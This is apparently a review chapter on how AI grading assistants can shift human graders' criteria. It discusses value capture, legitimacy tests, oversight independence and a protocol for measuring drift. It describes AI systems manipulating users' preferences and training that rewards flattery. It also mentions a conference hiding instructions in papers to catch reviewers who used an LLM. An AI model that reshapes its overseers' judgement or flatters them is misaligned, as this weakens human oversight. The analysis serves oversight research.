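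Finally, a developer can correct the assistant directly, for example by instructing it to give originality a weight of 0.6. In the first case in the table, a correction after the third round would bring the grader's weight back above 0.5 one round later. To make this correction, the developer has to know what the standard was or should be. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cautions that using LLMs to evaluate other LLMs adds uncertainty unless something anchors the results, such as validation by people or by performance on real tasks. People whose weights had fallen to 0.49 would be a poor anchor, because they would see little reason to restore 0.6.

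## Who sets the standard when criteria move

In the two-line model, a grader and an assistant can settle on a weight for originality that neither started with. If a candidate appealed a mark based on that weight, it would be unclear who should defend the weight. People who disagree about who set the standard may also mean different things by "set".

### Cause, source and authority

One party may cause a standard to change, another may supply its new content, and a third may have the recognised right to set and revise it. Suppose a head of department tells staff to adopt a rubric that an AI assistant drafted, and the university senate can overturn the decision. The head causes the change, the assistant supplies the criteria, and the senate has final authority.

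Most of the evidence on drift concerns what caused people's threshold to change and where the new one came from. Better chatbots may have caused Chatbot Arena's voters to raise their threshold, but the voters saw only answers, so no AI system supplied the new one. In Vicente and Matute's experiments with tissue samples, comparison with the control group shows that the system's labels caused participants' errors. Those errors matched the system's own, so the labels also supplied the new threshold.

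None of these experiments measured authority, and it is hard to see how one could. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers were more willing to leave a harsh mark in place when they thought an AI had given it. That behaviour doesn't give the AI the right to decide what mark four correct answers deserve. How an institution settles disagreements is better evidence of whose authority it recognises. Markers of the Key Stage 3 writing test who disagreed with the expert panel had to change their marking or risk losing the work. If a teacher and an AI assistant kept disagreeing, one could look at whether the school retrained the teacher or reconfigured the assistant.

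The teacher's authority has limits too. She can value originality as highly as she likes when she marks her own class's homework, but in a national examination the board sets the criteria and she decides only how they apply to each script. The University of Cambridge researchers want a human always to decide the final mark, but that leaves open who decides how much each criterion counts.

### The right to refuse

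The simplest view is that the human keeps the authority to set the standard, because influencing a decision doesn't confer the right to make it. A judge persuaded by a barrister still decides the case. Likewise, the grader can delete the assistant's criteria, override its marks or stop using it. People do reject a tool's output, as the Colorado caseworkers did when they explained away risk scores that conflicted with their own view.

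However, a grader can keep this right and still lose much of her ability to use it. To reject a standard, she needs a reason based on criteria she hasn't taken from the assistant. When she gives originality a weight of 0.6, she disagrees with the assistant about both essays in the earlier example, and either disagreement might make her ask what it rewards. Once her weight has fallen to 0.4, she agrees with it about both, so they give her no reason to object, even though the assistant still gives originality only half the weight she does.

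A teacher can object to the way an assistant has changed her marking as long as part of her own standard remains unchanged. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors rebuilding a ship at sea, who have to stand on some planks while they replace others. A teacher who now gives different weight to each criterion may still notice that the essays she passes bore her. The right to refuse an assistant's changes therefore protects people whom the assistant has only partly influenced, but it offers much less to a new teacher who has never marked without an assistant.

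### Ratifying by the assistant's measure

On a second view, the assistant comes to set the standard in practice. The grader signs off on every mark, but this is not an independent check if she judges the assistant's marks using criterion weights she took from it. Asking her periodically whether she is satisfied may not help. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a study of AI systems that can influence the preferences they serve, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that someone whose preferences a system has changed may ask it to continue.

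Everyone learns how to judge work from other people. An examiner who learned from a senior colleague to value structure is using their own judgment ten years later. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recalls a friend who taught him to love jazz by talking him through the thrill of live improvisation. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, a decade later, he had valued exactly the same things in jazz as she did.

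The comparison shows that people can borrow a standard without giving up authority over their later judgements. But it fits less well when someone never leaves the teacher. Pupils move on to other teachers who disagree with the first, while a grader may use one assistant for every batch of essays for years. Switching to another company's assistant may not expose her to much more disagreement if the two have similar standards. If her own standard can no longer develop away from the assistant's, the weight the assistant gives each criterion controls which essays pass, even though nobody has a duty to accept that weighting.

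### Value capture

Nguyen's term "value capture" describes how a person can keep the right to decide but stop using it. It requires, first, that a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit and usually simplified version of a value. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen says that "the simplified version takes over".

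Nguyen's main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. By his account, nobody ranked law schools before *US News & World Report* did. Some schools concentrated on academic research, others on corporate law or on serving poor communities. Applicants had to find out what each school focused on, which made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions from after the rankings appeared, and most of these applicants just wanted to get into the "best" school, as the ranking defined it. The ranking depended mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs.

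Most schools gave up their distinctive missions because schools that kept them fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. According to Nguyen, an administrator may pursue a higher ranking for the money without changing what she values, but many applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself.

Nguyen also describes a partial form, "application capture", which fits graders better. The person still describes her values in the old words, but she takes the criteria she uses in particular cases from an outside measure. For example, an academic may say he cares about truth but judge his own papers by their citations. A teacher could go on saying that originality matters most while passing clear, predictable essays. Using a simple measure is not capture if the person still judges the measure by the richer value. For instance, someone might count his steps for a few months, ask whether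 he feels healthier, and stop counting if he doesn't.

Assistants differ from Nguyen's metrics in several ways, including how easily users can adjust them. His metrics are rigid because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so its size varied with the soil and the weather. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it easier to administer from a distance, but acreage doesn't show how many people the land can feed. Nobody can adjust how a Fitbit counts steps to suit their own idea of health. But a teacher can tell an assistant to give originality more weight, or ask it for comments suited to one pupil, so using an assistant need not narrow her criteria to whatever is easy to count.

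In another respect, an assistant's standard may be harder to resist than a ranking. Applicants can find out what goes into a ranking, but a teacher usually has to infer an assistant's weights from its marks and comments. Some drift therefore falls outside Nguyen's definition, which requires an explicit expression of the value. The participants who learned a threshold from labels on tissue samples never saw it stated. A grader who moves the weight she gives a criterion halfway to the assistant's doesn't fit exactly either, because she has modified the weight she adopted.

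The incentives also differ. A law school loses money when it ignores the rankings, but a teacher loses nothing by ignoring an assistant, unless her school tracks how often she disagrees with it. Capture may not need incentives, though. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report on what the ranking left out. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care intensely about their rank, though no reward depended on it.

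### Developers, raters or nobody

An assistant's preference for clarity comes from the developers who chose its training data and wrote instructions for raters, and from the raters who chose between answers. On a third view, these people gain the authority to set the standard, and a teacher whose weight on originality falls toward 0.2 is adopting the taste of people she has never met. Carroll and colleagues give a good argument for this view, though they don't draw that conclusion themselves. If a system can change people's preferences, its developer has to decide whether it should serve the preferences they had before using it, the ones they have afterwards, or some combination. The training method favours one set of preferences over another even if the developer ignores the question.

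But developers can shape an assistant without choosing its standard for essays. Probably nobody at the companies in the University of Cambridge study decided that longer psychology essays deserved higher marks, and raters who compare answers about travel or computer code aren't thinking about essays. The raters may have taken some of their standards from an earlier assistant. Even a developer who did choose how an assistant weights each criterion would have no more right to decide how a school marks essays than a textbook publisher has. Developers can, however, measure and change those weights, which is a reason to hold them responsible for the assistant's influence.

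If no one chose the new weights, perhaps no one sets the standard. Green and Chen make a similar argument about government risk scores. Judges largely determine pretrial policy by how they balance risk against liberty in practice. If a risk score makes them weigh risk more heavily, a tool that officials adopted to improve predictions has also changed policy. Nobody debated or voted for the change, and it may escape scrutiny for a long time because the judges don't notice it in themselves. This argument assumes that judges would react as the laypeople in the experiment did, and the evidence from real courts is weaker.

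A standard can also lose content that nobody decided to remove, even when everyone concerned helps write it. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, where humanities staff agreed on targets to put to the administration. The targets were 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to include creativity, and nobody had argued against it, but the group had no way to track it from year to year. A department might leave originality out of its criteria in the same way if it wants criteria that an AI judge can apply reliably.

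Still, an unintended change becomes someone's decision once people know about it. Green and Chen mention that more than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations had warned that pretrial risk assessments would make judges harsher. An official who hears such a warning and keeps the tool without checking its effects has chosen to accept whatever weights result. Green and Chen also want governments to gather evidence and hold a democratic debate before they adopt these tools. That proposal makes sense only if someone has the right to set those weights and has so far failed to use it.

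These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different senses of setting a standard. A new weight of 0.4 may have come mostly from raters' preferences without anyone choosing it, and the teacher or her examination board may still have the right to change it. Whether they should change it depends partly on how good it is and partly on how it came about.

### When a change of criteria is legitimate

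A change in a person's standard can be illegitimate even if the new standard is better, for example if someone deceived her into adopting it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Freezing everyone's criteria as they were before AI assistants would therefore not be a solution, because it would prevent legitimate changes too.

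One proposal is that a change in criteria is legitimate if the person's earlier self would endorse it. The grader whose weight on originality fell from 0.6 to 0.4 now fails essay A and passes essay B. Both decisions are wrong by her earlier weights and right by her later ones. If she judges the change using only the weights, each self will prefer its own weights.

Carroll and colleagues give this problem a formal shape. In the usual model, an AI system tries to maximise a total reward, and one fixed function determines the reward for everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues let the function vary with the person's state of mind, which the system can influence. The same events then have more than one total:

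total by the earlier self's standard = Σ R₀(t)

total by the later self's standard = Σ R_H(t)

Here R₀(t) is the value the person at the start would put on what happens at step t, and R_H(t) is the value the person at the end would put on it. In one example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He would never want to see them at the start, but would always want to once converted. A system that follows the earlier Bob's preferences doesn't show them to him. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, then under the same rule it would keep him one, and convert him again if he ever changed his mind.

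A person can also endorse a change and later regret it. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, then keeps him writing poetry even though he now hates being a poet.

Requiring the earlier self to endorse the result would also rule out a good deal of education. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) discusses people trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. Someone who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music can't fully say what is good about it, but she has an inkling and knows her grasp is incomplete. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value she will understand properly only after she has changed.

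This suggests asking whether the earlier self would endorse how the person learned, whatever weights she ends up giving each criterion. A teacher who suspects that she undervalues structure, and uses an assistant to learn to see it, would pass this test. If her weights instead shift while she is trying to finish ninety essays by Monday, she was not aspiring to change them. But people also pick up harmless tastes from friends without meaning to, so aspiration can't be a requirement for every legitimate change. It also doesn't protect people from bad teaching, since someone who sincerely wants to mark well may learn from an assistant that overvalues long sentences.

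A second proposal relies on the grader's later self, who has seen more essays and knows both standards from experience. But whatever changed her standard may also have made her approve of the change. Her approval is evidence of improvement only if it is more likely after a good change than after a bad one. If 90% of graders whose standards improved would approve of the change, and so would 90% of graders whose standards got worse, then a grader's approval is no evidence of which group she belongs to.

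Carroll and colleagues show that a system serving only the later self would be right to convert Bob, because he would approve afterwards. They see something similar in standard RLHF, where raters judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward flattery or an authoritative tone.

Another reason for caution is that, according to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), people who have chosen between two options often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A teacher who has accepted hundreds of an assistant's marks may approve of its standard partly because she accepted them.

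Reflection is more informative when it draws on something the assistant didn't supply. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people test a value by living with it and noticing how their lives go. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the usual difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for climbs he could do elegantly, and came home happy. Similarly, a teacher could notice whether the pupils she now ranks highest have anything to say in class, or ask a colleague who marks without an assistant to defend the essays she now fails. The change in her criteria may also have affected how she interprets this evidence, but it is still a better test than asking whether she is happy with her marking.

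Another proposal is that the person must have known about the influence. If she knows, she can try to resist, and concealing an influence can wrong her even if it does her good. But knowing doesn't protect people very well. Most participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the system's advice, yet the group as a whole still picked up its errors. People buy Fitbits because they expect the step counts to motivate them, and Nguyen thinks the counts can still capture them. He compares their consent to clicking through a software licence, which people can accept or reject but can't edit. A grader would need to know more than that an assistant might influence her. For example, it would help to know that it gives clarity a weight of 0.8 and that her own weight has moved halfway to that figure.

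Finally, one could require that the change can be undone, so that nobody has to decide which self is right. If the teacher has kept her old rubric and some essays she marked with it, she can try to return to her earlier standard. But she will decide whether to return using the weights she has now, so she may never want to. Some good changes also can't be undone. A teacher who has learned to recognise a circular argument, for example, can't decide to stop noticing it. Being able to undo a change is a sensible precaution when nobody knows whether the change was good, but it doesn't make the change legitimate.

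Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which permits an AI system to influence someone only if every version of her that could result would find the outcome at least as good as having no system. The earlier and later graders might both welcome help with a paragraph they had misread. But they disagree about essays A and B, so the rule would forbid the change in weights. In cases like Bob's, the rule only allows the system to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find serious weaknesses in all of them.

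Kanwal and Tran combine several requirements, including that people endorse the changes on reflection and that limits on manipulation apply. A combination is harder to satisfy by accident, but applying it still requires an account of which influences are manipulative, and much of the dispute is about that. The four proposals seem more useful as evidence than as definitions. A grader who never set out to learn from the assistant, and doesn't know that she now weighs the criteria differently, has a weak claim to have made the new standard her own.

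For people who apply a public standard, passing all four tests would not be enough to justify changing it. A judge might want to learn from a risk score, know how it affects her, and endorse the result after long reflection, but she would still have no right to give liberty less weight than the law requires.

### Sincere checks that are not independent

For scalable oversight, it matters where a checker's standard came from even if the change was legitimate. A human check on an AI system is most useful when the two make different mistakes. Suppose an assistant approves 20% of the bad work it sees, and so does a human checker. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the bad work. Now suppose that the checker applies a standard taken from the assistant in a share s of cases, and in those cases approves whatever it approves. Then

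share of bad work that both approve = 0.2 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.2]

This is 12% when s is 0.5 and 20% when s is 1, when she catches none of the assistant's mistakes. She may still read every piece of work carefully and believe every verdict she gives.

A checker can become more accurate but catch fewer of an assistant's mistakes. Suppose the assistant approves 20% of bad work and the checker independently approves 30%, so together they let through 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If she then adopts the assistant's standard completely, she approves the same 20% that it does, and together they let through 20%. The change helps an employer who relies on her verdicts alone, but hurts one who uses her to catch the assistant's mistakes.

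Deferring to an assistant also makes people's judgments less independent of it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues' study, in which participants outscored both the chat assistant and unaided people. They suggest that some of this apparent success for human oversight may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the others. Alone, she scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. If a model scores 70% on every kind of question, deferring to it on the ones she doesn't know raises her score to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82%. She beats the model without catching any of its mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer herself. As questions get harder and she knows fewer of the answers, her score approaches the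 model's.

On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. This fits the strategy, though harder questions might also take more discussion. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full and so could rarely answer from their own knowledge. In Recchia and colleagues' own main experiment, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

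Recchia and colleagues studied people's judgments on questions with correct answers, not changes in what people value. Hiding the assistant's answer until the checker has given her own would keep her from deferring to it, but it would not make her judgment independent again if her criteria had already changed.

No checker is completely independent, because everyone's standards come partly from other people. Two examiners who trained in the same department, for example, share some mistakes. Oversight has a particular problem when the checker's standard comes from the system she is checking. A teacher may have chosen to learn about structure from an assistant and be glad, years later, that she did. She is entitled to mark by that standard, but her agreement with the assistant about structure gives nobody else a further reason to trust the assistant.

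## Measuring drift and keeping an independent standard

An exam board that relies on graders to catch an assistant's mistakes needs to know whether the graders still judge by their own standard. Asking them is a poor test. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about the AI-written reviews that AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference, was trying out. Most reviewers said the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation of the paper, while a minority said they had. The majority may be right, but they could also have missed a change, as some people in Green and Chen's experiment seem to have done when they gave risk more weight.

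### A protocol in six steps

The closest published design, in Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), is for fact-checking. It proposes testing people alone, randomly assigning them to practise with or without an AI, and testing them alone again after a delay of, for example, 7 to 14 days. The later claims are all new because the design is meant to measure accuracy. Measuring a standard also requires repeated items and the assistant's own scores. The protocol could be adapted to essay grading as follows.

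1. Before seeing the assistant, graders write down their criteria. They then grade a set of essays alone, giving each essay a score on every criterion, an overall score and a pass or fail.
2. Researchers randomly assign half the graders to use the assistant for several months. The other half grade similar essays without it.
3. Some essays from the first set become reference items, which reappear unannounced among new essays in later rounds.
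4. Every month or two, both groups grade a batch alone, at least a week after the assisted group last used the assistant.
5. From the unaided rounds, the researchers estimate each group's list of criteria, weights and threshold separately.
6. The assistant grades the same essays. The researchers check whether each part of the assisted group's standard has moved toward the assistant's by more than the other group's has.

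The assistant has to regrade the reference essays in every round because its standard can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that switching to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Without regrading, a shift in the assistant's scores toward the graders' could be mistaken for the graders adopting its standard. In the study, regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

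Random error can also look like drift. A grader whose first scores happened to be unusually far from the assistant's will probably score closer to it next time, even if she hasn't used it. This also happens in the unassisted group, so researchers can subtract that group's change from the assisted group's. A study that selected the graders who started furthest from the assistant, and had no comparison group, would almost always find apparent drift, even if the assistant had no effect.

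The unaided rounds may slow drift, because they give assisted graders regular practice at judging alone. Trattner suggests randomising who takes an intermediate test. In this design, a random subset of assisted graders could skip the monthly rounds and grade alone only at the end.

### Separating weights from leniency

A pair of essays with opposite strengths can distinguish a change of weights from a change of leniency. In the earlier example, essay A scores 4 + 5w and essay B scores 9 − 5w, where w is the weight on originality, so

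average of A and B = 6.5

A − B = 10w − 5

The average doesn't depend on the weights, so it changes only if the grader becomes harsher or more lenient. Adding half a point to every score doesn't affect the gap, so the gap changes only if her weights do. When w falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the gap goes from 1 to −1 and the average stays at 6.5.

This works only if she still gives A a 9 for originality, so the protocol includes a score for each criterion. Real essays are rarely such neat opposites, so researchers would use many of them and a regression like the one Zhang and colleagues used. The scientists in that study rated some criteria much less consistently than others. Agreement between a person's two ratings of the same idea was 0.60 for originality and 0.28 for clarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. Inconsistent scores make a criterion's estimated weight too small. If an assistant taught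 graders to score clarity more consistently, its estimated weight could rise even though they valued it no more. One remedy is to use a separate panel's scores in the regression instead of the graders' own.

Researchers can estimate a grader's threshold by finding the panel mark at which she passes half the essays. If she becomes half a point more generous but still names 6.5 as her pass mark, researchers would see the change in her verdicts but not in her stated pass mark.

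It is harder to measure which criteria graders use, but their comments give some evidence. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) sorted the content of conference reviews by the aspect of the paper discussed. Reviews written with an LLM gave more space to summary and less to originality. Reviewers did not use LLMs at random, and an LLM may have written some of the text, so the difference may not reflect what the reviewers valued. Comments from rounds graded without an assistant would avoid the second problem. Researchers could also give graders pairs of essays that differ only in a feature the assistant mentions often, such as the use of sources, and pairs that differ only in a feature it ignores. If graders had adopted a criterion from the assistant, they would start to distinguish between the essays in the first kind of pair but not the second.

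### How many graders it takes

Zhang and colleagues' data give a rough idea of the numbers. They did not do the following calculations, which are this reference's own arithmetic. One person's rating of an unchanged idea differed between the two waves with a standard deviation of about 2.24 points on a ten-point scale. Suppose the assisted group's scores drift by half a point more than the unassisted group's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, with one reference item per person, each group needs

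n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.24² / 0.5² ≈ 315

people, or about 630 in all. Detecting a quarter of a point would take four times as many.

Fewer graders are needed if each one grades more reference items, because random errors partly cancel in an average. Averaging over more items does not remove real differences in how far each grader's standard moves. The table shows the number of graders needed in each group under two assumptions about the variation in Zhang and colleagues' data.

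| Reference essays per grader | All of the variation is random error | One-fifth is real differences between graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 315 |
| 5 | 63 | 113 |
| 10 | 32 | 88 |

Zhang and colleagues also recommend repeating more than one item per person. They repeated only one because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

When the weight w changes by 0.1, the gap between the scores for essays A and B changes by one point. If each grader scores one such pair and the errors are independent, detecting a 0.1 difference in w between the groups would take about 158 people in each.

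All these figures assume that essay marks are as noisy as ratings of research ideas, but a detailed rubric might make the marks less noisy. Trattner declines to recommend a standard sample size because the right size depends on the items, the people and the smallest effect that matters. Some graders will drop out. If 80% return for the final round, a study that needs 315 graders in each group has to recruit about 394 per group.

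Finding no significant drift does not show that there is none. Trattner's remedy is to decide beforehand the largest drift that would be too small to matter, then require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within that limit in either direction. With 315 people in each group and one reference item, the interval would extend about 0.29 points either side of the estimate. To rule out a drift of half a point in either direction, the estimate would have to be within about 0.2 points of zero.

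### Judging first

The most common safeguard is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI assistant's, so that a suggested score can't anchor it. In a semester-long experiment described in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants received AI-drafted feedback only after they had finished grading. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, in which reviewers received AI feedback after submitting their reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that about 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews, which became longer and more informative.

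In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. When the suggestion differed from their first choice, they switched to it 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 18% lower for each doubling of the time they had spent on their first choice.

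Spillner and colleagues suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought about. Their analysis was exploratory, though, and they did not control how long people took. People who naturally deliberate longer may also be harder to persuade. Everyone chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, so the analysis doesn't show how often people would have followed the suggestion if they had seen it first.

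Holding more firmly to a first judgement is a disadvantage when the assistant is right. Participants who had chosen wrongly switched to a correct suggestion only 48% of the time, and those who had chosen correctly switched to a wrong one 34% of the time. Judging first may reduce both kinds of switch. It also takes longer. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced overreliance but were less popular with users.

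Advice can still sway people who have already made their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one, and its influence grew under time pressure. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases experts gave up a correct assessment because of wrong advice.

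For drift, the more serious limit is that judging first protects only one score at a time. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, even the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answers moved toward its bias. A teacher who grades each essay before seeing the assistant's mark still sees hundreds of its marks in a year, and her own grading could move in the same way. The experiment with teaching assistants would not have detected such a drift, because it randomised students instead of teaching assistants. A change in how the teaching assistants graded would probably have affected both groups of students.

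### Letting people choose what matters

Graders can also write down their criteria before the assistant suggests any. A grader who has searched her own memory first is less likely to overlook what a suggested list omits. If she dates her list, she can later tell which criteria were her own and which she adopted. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the study by Choi and colleagues, experts working unaided found topics that GPT-4 had missed. In the EvalGen study, only two participants graded before they saw suggestions, which is too few for a comparison. Writing a list takes effort, and graders need to be able to add criteria they recall or discover later.

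Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, proposes a different division of labour in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* She objects to two common ways of involving people in automated evaluation. If people correct a model's scores, those scores anchor their judgment, and a developer who feeds the corrections back to the model spreads the bias. If people judge first, grading long answers alone against a complex rubric, the work is slow and different people overlook different things.

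In Dietz's approach, experts decide which pieces of information, called nuggets, a good answer must contain. An LLM then searches large numbers of answers for them. Suppose a history teacher decides that an essay on the causes of the First World War must mention the alliance system, the naval arms race and the assassination in Sarajevo. The LLM searches ninety essays for passages that mention each one, however they are worded. The teacher never sees a suggested mark, and her list determines what counts.

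Dietz notes that evaluation by nuggets is more than two decades old, but she reports no trial of its effect on people's standards. An LLM can match nuggets to text badly, for example by accepting a vague reference to "tensions between allies" as a mention of the alliance system, so someone has to check a sample. The method suits content that an expert can list in advance. A teacher can't list her pupils' original ideas in advance, so a human reader would still need to judge originality. Dietz's group is working on ways to help experts create the nuggets. If that help includes suggestions from an LLM, the omission problem could return in the step that relies most on the person.

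### Keeping some evaluators unassisted

An institution can have some of its graders work permanently without the assistant. Because the assistant has not directly influenced their judgements, a widening gap between their judgements and those of their assisted colleagues is a sign of drift. The largest attempt at such a comparison shows how hard it is to maintain. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. Some reviewers had to work without an LLM. Others could use one to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work.

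The policy made almost no difference to scores. Among 940 papers with reviews from both randomised groups, the average difference was 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviewers who could use an LLM wrote slightly longer reviews. Acceptance rates also hardly differed between papers randomly assigned to the two policies.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites earlier research in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. Reviewers who choose to use AI may be more generous anyway. ICML's trial used random assignment, which removes that explanation, and found no difference in average scores. But the policy it tested banned the kind of help most likely to change a reviewer's standard. The trial also had no later round without LLMs, and reviewers could give the same average scores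 while weighing criteria differently.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those who were supposed to work without an LLM said they had used one, as did 91.5% of those allowed to use one. Of those allowed, 36.5% reported at least one banned use. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that would make an LLM insert two telltale phrases into its output. They caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their papers. However, the check flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, and it could catch only people who gave the paper itself to an LLM.

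Rule-breaking makes drift harder to detect. If the survey figures are right, the two groups differed in LLM use by 69 percentage points instead of 100, so a comparison would show only about 69% of the effect of LLM use. By this reference's arithmetic, a study of graders with the same rate of rule-breaking would need about 660 people in each group (315 / 0.69²) to detect a half-point effect. Schools could reduce the problem by holding the unaided rounds in a supervised room.

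NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, is running an experiment in 2026 that assigns each of a reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no assistance, free use of an LLM, or use with structured guidance. The LLM is built into the reviewing site, which logs every exchange and so will record what kind of help reviewers ask for. However, the same person may review one paper with the LLM and the next without it. If using the LLM changes her standard, the change will carry into her unassisted reviews and make the three conditions look more alike.

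Rotating graders in and out of the unassisted group has the same weakness, although it gives everyone practice at judging alone. A permanent group allows a cleaner comparison, but its members lose any speed and accuracy the assistant would add. AI may still influence their standard, because they talk to assisted colleagues and read essays that pupils wrote with AI. Their standard may also drift for other reasons, as the Key Stage 3 markers' did, so a gap between the groups doesn't show which one judges better.

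### Returning to reference items

Reference items can correct drift as well as measure it. If graders now give unchanged essays half a point more than they used to, the exam board can subtract half a point from their new marks. Chen and colleagues used this method, called re-anchoring, to remove most of the shared rise in harsh verdicts on Chatbot Arena.

Subtracting a constant from a grader's marks corrects for leniency but not for a change in how she weights an essay's qualities. If only her weights have changed, the average mark for essays A and B is the same as before, so the correction is zero and both essays still get the wrong verdict by her old standard. The board would have to adjust marks according to each essay's strengths, or retrain her using reference essays with their original marks.

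Retraining could teach graders which marks are usual without teaching them to tell good essays from bad. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that human markers gave a set of physics essays an average of 66.3. AI models averaged 53.6 with only the mark scheme and 64.0 when five marked example scripts were added. But the human markers agreed with one another so little that a model could match their average just by learning the usual marks. The board should therefore test retrained graders on reference essays they haven't studied, and check how they rank the essays as well as their average mark.

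Graders may recognise reference essays, so the board needs a large enough supply to rotate. Marking them also takes time away from live work. Their original marks should date from before the assistant arrived, or they will reflect a standard that had already drifted.

Regrading even a perfect set of essays would show only that the standard had moved, not whether the new standard was better or worse. If graders now give an essay a 6.0 instead of a 7.0, the old mark may have been too generous. A panel could discuss the essay without knowing which mark was older, but its members would be applying their own standards.

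Freezing the rubric is a stricter way to keep a standard in place. It stops an assistant from adding criteria, but it also stops graders from acting on what they learn. The EvalGen participant who noticed that outputs treated hashtags inconsistently could not have added a rule. A compromise is to fix the rubric for one marking season and revise it between seasons, with a written reason for each change. Before adopting a revision, graders would mark the reference essays under both versions to see which verdicts it reverses.

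A frozen rubric also fixes only the wording. Graders can still reinterpret it, as two developers in the EvalGen study did with the rule about proper nouns. A teacher could keep "argues clearly" on her rubric for years but come to count only tidy paragraphs like the assistant's as clear.
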